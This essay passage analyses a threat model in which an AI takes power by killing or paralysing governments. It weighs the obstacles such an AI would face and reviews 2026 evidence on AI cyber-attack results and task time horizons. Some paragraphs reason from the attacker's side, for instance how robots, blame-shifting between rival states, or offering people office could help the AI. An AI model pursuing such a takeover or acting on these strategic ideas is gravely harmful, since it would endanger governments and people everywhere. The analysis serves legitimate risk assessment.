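Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step in such a scenario needs its own evidence. Reasons to think an AI could disrupt governments don't show that those governments would never recover. In the historical cases, even states that lost many leaders at once recovered. Anyone predicting permanent paralysis has to explain what would stop people from organizing again in the following weeks.

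### What works against the attacker

An AI runs on electricity and chips that people supply. AI Impacts points out that the processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and that much of the skill needed to make new ones exists only in the minds of engineers around the world. So an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. It could practise the necessary skills first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying.

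This is a good argument against sudden extermination, but a weaker one against decapitation, which leaves the power-station workers and chip engineers alive. An AI's need for these workers might even make decapitation more attractive, because the AI could try to paralyze resistance while keeping the economy running. A critic complains that the argument includes no serious attempt to imagine how an AI might get around these obstacles. Robots would make an AI less dependent on human workers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run and might one day cost less than one dollar an hour, though a robot with good hands would still have to learn each job.

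As long as an AI needs people, some of them can hurt it without waiting for orders. Suppose 500 people could each disconnect one data centre, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so on their own initiative. On average about ten would act, and at least one almost certainly would. Ten closures might stop an AI confined to a dozen sites, but they would hardly affect one running in all 500, which would take organized resistance to stop. Acting without orders is therefore most useful early, when people are also least sure that they are right to act.

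Nuclear forces might deter an AI even though it has no cities to lose. If it killed a government's leaders, a commander with pre-delegated launch authority might start a war that destroyed power stations and chip factories. An AI that needed them would have reason not to provoke such a war. This deterrent might fail if the AI had no long-term goals or hoped to direct the retaliation at another country.

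Attacks on leaders can also unite divided people, as the American attack on Aideed's allies did in Somalia. An AI that killed several governments would give rival countries an unusually clear common enemy, provided they knew it was responsible. If they blamed each other, their anger would help the AI. Some people might also prefer to make terms with it, particularly if it offered them protection or office. Survivors would be much more likely to unite if somebody they trusted could quickly show them what had happened.

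### What present AI systems can do

AI models have done much better in tests of attacking computer networks in 2026 than in any earlier year. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. They worked without human help and succeeded in every run they completed. In April the best model had only just managed to break into the institute's small, weakly defended network.

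Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of 168 dollars. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took 42.6 hours. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold out much longer.

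The institute agreed with OpenAI that both models are "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. Such a model removes one of the main practical doubts about whether an AI could interfere with the networks governments depend on.

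The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error also gave the models a head start, and no security team was trying to stop them.

An exercise with human attackers suggests how much a security team can matter. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, got into the networks of both a water facility and a government organization. Staff at the water facility quickly detected the testers and cut them off, but the government organization did not act on the security alerts it received. Two organizations are too few to show what is typical, and an AI might move faster than the testers. Still, the result is a reason to worry about losing the duty staff who respond to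 alerts, as well as the ministers above them.

AI models have also improved quickly at long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

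The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of how long humans take were consistently wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and an attack on several governments would be messier still.

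The tasks behind a time horizon of 27 hours mostly involve software, and a program can check the answers. The figure does not mean that a model fails after 27 hours, or that it could run a conspiracy for that long. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

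Decapitation would require a lot of this kind of judgment. An attacker has to guess which official other people will obey, how a frightened cabinet will react and whether the next leader will be more dangerous than the last. Human governments with large intelligence services have often guessed wrong. Neither the cyber tests nor the time horizons measure whether an AI would do better.
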